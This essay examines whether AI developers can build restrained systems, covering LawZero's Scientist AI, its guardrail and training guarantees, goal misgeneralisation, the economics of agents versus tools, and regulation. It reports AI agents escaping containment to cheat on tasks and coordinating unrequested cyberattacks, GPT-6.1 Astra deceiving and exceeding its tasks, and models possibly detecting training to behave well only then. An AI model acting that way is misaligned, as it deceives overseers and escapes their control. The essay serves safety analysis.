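In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should proceed cautiously when a harm may be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. Recent incidents give some support to that caution. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that in 2026 escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. But the principle doesn't favour keeping AI systems ignorant of causes over restricting them in other ways. If removing a system's goals makes it equally safe and leaves it more useful, developers should do that instead.

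### Tool AI and AI services

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it but does not drive the car. Tool AI does not act, but it still makes causal predictions. A route planner, for example, has to estimate how long each route would take if the driver chose it.

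Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that developers could reach very high levels of capability through a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of these services would act, and some would help develop new services. Drexler would restrict the scope and duration of each system's goals, so that no single agent would have to pursue broad, long-term goals.

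### How Scientist AI works

The most detailed current proposal is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who leads research at the Montreal nonprofit LawZero. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide dangerous agency into three components: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a tendency to favour some outcomes over others). They claim that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. LawZero aims to make the system as intelligent as possible while limiting its affordances and goal-directedness.

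Under their strict definition of goal-directedness, a classifier that only estimates probabilities has no goal, but one whose developer gave one class twice as much weight has a preference. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, so a sepsis alarm that its developer tuned to avoid missed cases is slightly goal-directed.

In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of any proposed answer to a question. The design weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short its description is. A theory that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives an action a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the system should answer 20%. Ordinary training might have produced a model that relied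 on either theory alone and answered confidently.

Scientist AI therefore keeps the causal understanding that the four-premise argument would remove. It should not, for example, make the barometer mistake.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the design. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, for example, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets 0.05. Before training, software sorts the data into facts, such as verified measurements, and records of what people said. A politician's forecast of global warming would enter the data only as something the politician said, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it was true. This sorting is meant to let the Predictor explain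 human statements without imitating the people who made them. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the sorting software but does not give a finished algorithm.

A guardrail then checks each answer before release. It estimates the probability of harm with and without releasing the answer, and blocks the answer when the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing harm. If withholding it would leave a 1% chance, the difference is ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 3.7.

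This measure is most sensitive to increases from a low starting point. Raising a risk from one in a million to 42 in a million produces the same difference of 3.7, while raising it from 50% to 70% produces only 0.8. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the tiny increase and allow the large one. This rule suits extreme harms, but designers would probably need a different one for common harms.

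### How training is meant to prevent hidden goals

An accurate predictor might still have an incentive to influence events. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants his World Cup prediction to be correct, and who could ensure this by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. Bengio and colleagues try to remove this incentive with consequence-invariant training. Developers score the Predictor only on how well it accounts for a fixed dataset. They must not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after they released its predictions.

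Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that this training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of some harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. These values are illustrative, and Bengio and colleagues do not measure either quantity.

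The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Shortcut learning gives some reason to doubt this, because one shortcut can cause thousands of errors in the same direction, as when the background rule mislabels every cow on sand. A Predictor that had learned to associate technical wording with safety might underestimate the danger of many related requests without having any hidden goal. The bound allows for such accidents through C, but gradient descent's tendency to find simple cues suggests that C could be large.

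Having customers would also make consequence-invariance hard to maintain. If a company kept whichever version led more customers to renew, it would be choosing between Predictors by the effects of their answers, which consequence-invariance forbids. A commercial developer would therefore have to ignore much of the feedback that software companies normally use to improve their products.

### Predictions that change what they predict

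A prediction can influence events even if the system that made it has no causal model. Suppose a widely trusted program forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a risk of 5%, customers stay calm and the bank's chance of failing is 5%. If it publishes 99%, customers withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average squared error is 0.0475 for the calm forecast and only 0.0099 for the alarming one. A developer who tried both versions on many banks and kept the one with the lower error would choose the alarming version, which causes nearly all the banks to fail.

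A correlational program can't warn anyone about this, because it doesn't represent the effect of publishing its forecast. The 2026 Predictor treats publication as an intervention, written do(Q̃ = q), where Q̃ is the published forecast and q is its value. It could report that the bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, and a 99% chance if it is 99%. Separate code would then choose between the two forecasts using rules that people can inspect.

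As another solution, the 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no influence. This question is more useful for a sepsis alarm anyway, because a doctor wants to know a patient's risk without the treatment the alarm might prompt. Self-fulfilling predictions are therefore a reason to give a predictor more causal knowledge.

### Shortcuts in goals

Correlational systems also cause harm through ordinary shortcuts, such as the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia model. When a system takes actions, a shortcut can affect the goal it learns. In goal misgeneralisation, this goal produces the intended behaviour in training and safety tests but not in use.

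Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand wall. They still jumped over obstacles skilfully, so their abilities had carried over to the new levels even though the intended goal had not.

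Withholding causal knowledge would not have prevented this failure, and adding it would not necessarily have helped. An agent could know exactly how each button moves the character and still run to the wall, because nothing in its training showed whether its designers wanted it to reach the coin or the wall. Training it on levels with the coin in other places would have shown that the coin was the goal.

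The experiment gives a better reason to limit AI systems' actions than to limit their causal knowledge. When a classifier has learned the wrong rule, a person may notice the wrong label before acting on it, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal uses all its skill to pursue it.

### Causal models in safety engineering

Safety engineers need to know what will happen if a valve sticks or a program gets new permissions, and these are questions about interventions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how Scientist AI could forecast the consequences of installing a software patch that an agent proposes. Independent checks and operating limits would add further protection.

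A correlational monitor could approve a harmful action. Suppose engineers install risky patches only at night, when few customers are online. The records may then show fewer serious outages after risky patches than after safe ones, and the monitor might approve a risky patch at noon. To avoid this, the monitor has to estimate how likely an outage would be if engineers installed the patch at noon, or P(outage | do(install at noon)).

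A defender of the restriction could reply that engineers can use causal models themselves and still sell correlational products. That would work for a sepsis score, which a hospital can evaluate in a trial, but not for an agent that proposes thousands of different actions a day, because its monitor has to predict the effects of each action before the agent takes it.

### From answers to actions

A system that only answers questions becomes part of an agent when someone carries out its answers. The 2025 paper describes a loop in which a user asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has a program carry out the answer, reports the result, and asks again. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot model GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which put the model in such a loop and let it search the web and write files.

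Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the Predictor in an agent. The proof also does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organization is currently researching such agents.

They argue in defence that the agency would at least be visible. In a Scientist AI system, goals and actions belong in ordinary program code that people can read, and the guardrail can block harmful requests. This is an advantage over a model with goals hidden in its parameters, but it depends on who runs the system. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious loops, but anyone with a copy of the model could remove the guardrail.

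### Why agents outcompete tools

Gwern Branwen argued in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tool AIs. An agent doesn't have to wait for people to approve its actions, so it works faster and costs less. It may also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time.

Human approval can cause long delays. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps of one second each, and a person needs 30 seconds to check a step. An agent working without these checks finishes in about 17 minutes, while a tool whose user checks every step takes 8.6 hours. If an automatic guardrail sends only one step in a hundred to a person, the task takes about 22 minutes. Customers would probably accept that delay, which makes a guarded agent much easier to sell than a tool. But no person checks the other 990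 steps, so safety depends on the guardrail correctly identifying the steps that need human review.

Branwen's point about learning is harder to answer. The 2025 paper replies that a system without goals can still help design experiments, because it can estimate how much each one would reduce its uncertainty. A scientist or a simple program could then run the most informative one. This might work well in a laboratory, where an experiment takes weeks and a human decision adds little delay. But in software, where an agent can run a test every second, waiting for people would be a serious handicap.

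Most of the evidence on why companies buy agents supports Branwen, since customers mainly want to get work done. But they don't always demand full autonomy. Programmers often review an agent's code before using it, and this limited form of tool AI has survived in the market so far.

### LawZero's progress in 2026

LawZero has raised far more money than most safety projects. It began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In February 2026, Canada's AI minister said that the government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero and that the lab planned to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). The chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources in July that LawZero (2026) called essential for training and testing core components at scale.

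In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). The nonprofit will use the money to open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). But that is less than a third of what AMI Labs alone has raised for its world models.

The technical results are at an earlier stage. The papers LawZero lists are mostly theory and experiments on other developers' models. In one experiment, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could often locate the disturbance exactly. Developers apply one of these disturbances, dropout, during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to detect that it is being trained. Such a model might behave well only during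 training, which would undermine many safety tests. The result is useful for safety research in general, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

LawZero's funding shows that a restrained project can survive on public money and donations, but none of that money came from sales, so it isn't evidence that customers would pay for restraint.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

In September 2026, OpenAI gave up the planned release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that it was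 more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its assigned tasks.

The decision had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) explains in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Customers buy agents for this ability. A leading developer can evidently withhold a more capable agent, at least for a while.

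But this was a mild test of restraint, because OpenAI rejected one faulty model while it continued to sell agents. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new product to sell. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, so customers expecting a new model in October waited only a few weeks longer.

OpenAI's safety and commercial interests were also roughly aligned. An agent that deceives its users and goes beyond its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI could have lost customers over it. A harder case would be a model that customers liked but that mostly endangered other people.

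### Rules that would protect a restrained developer

Jackson welcomes OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. To see why relying on companies is risky, suppose two developers serve the same customers, and each must choose between selling an agent and selling only a tool. The table shows the first developer's yearly profit.

| | Rival sells a tool | Rival sells an agent |
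|---|---|---|
| Developer sells a tool | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer sells an agent | $9 billion | $5 billion |

Selling an agent is more profitable than holding back, whatever the rival does. If the rival sells one, a developer that holds back loses $4 billion a year. If a rule requires both to hold back, each earns $4 billion instead of $5 billion, so restraint costs only $1 billion. A rule that binds every competitor therefore makes restraint much easier to survive, though still less profitable than selling.

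The rule would need strong enforcement. A developer whose rival obeys could gain $5 billion by breaking it, so if regulators catch half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion. The rule must also cover freely available models and foreign companies that sell to the same customers, or buyers will switch to them.

Voluntary agreements are weaker because, in this example, both companies earn more when both sell agents. To keep such an agreement, they would have to value safety for its own sake or fear a disaster that would ruin them too. An agreement between competitors to withhold products may also break antitrust law. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* that Anthropic and OpenAI told British lawmakers in October that voluntary pledges were not enough.

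A requirement to test models before release would suit cases like GPT-6.1 Astra, because a rival with an equally faulty model would have to hold it back too. But the testers would need to be independent. Linford also cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what their outside evaluators publish. A regulator that saw only developer-approved results would be in much the same position as a hospital relying on a vendor's accuracy figures.

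Liability could help with smaller harms but not with the largest, since no company can pay out more than it owns. Governments could instead require an independent guardrail on agents that do dangerous kinds of work. Developers would then have to buy something like Scientist AI, and restraint would no longer put any one of them at a disadvantage. The requirement would achieve little if each developer could choose the most lenient guardrail on the market.

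### Narrow products and the frontier

Suppliers of many narrow products lose little by leaving out the ability to act. A hospital that buys a sepsis score wants a warning, and a customer with photographs to sort wants labels. Leaving out causal knowledge as well adds little safety, because a sepsis score can't take control of anything. A causal model that helped doctors decide whom to treat could do a lot of good at little extra risk.

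The 2025 paper accepts that narrow systems that act, such as self-driving cars, might operate safely if their knowledge and actions are limited, although it warns that several such systems could collude. Robotaxi companies could stay in business under limits on where and how their cars drive, but a ban on AI systems that act would end their business because they sell driving.

Restraint matters more for the most capable general models, but it also costs more in lost sales. These models have already absorbed causal knowledge from text, so withholding it is impractical. Preventing them from acting would mean giving up a large part of the market, because customers increasingly buy them to act. Guardrails are the most realistic option left, but they have to keep up with the systems they monitor. LawZero's co-president Sam Ramadori says in The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save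 the world from AI* that safety is getting worse as models get smarter every month.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Training such a system from scratch could cost as much as training the agent, and LawZero has much less money than the companies that build agents. In the short term, LawZero plans to avoid this expense by adapting an existing frontier model. But that model would already have been trained to imitate people and seek their approval, the kind of training Scientist AI is meant to replace.
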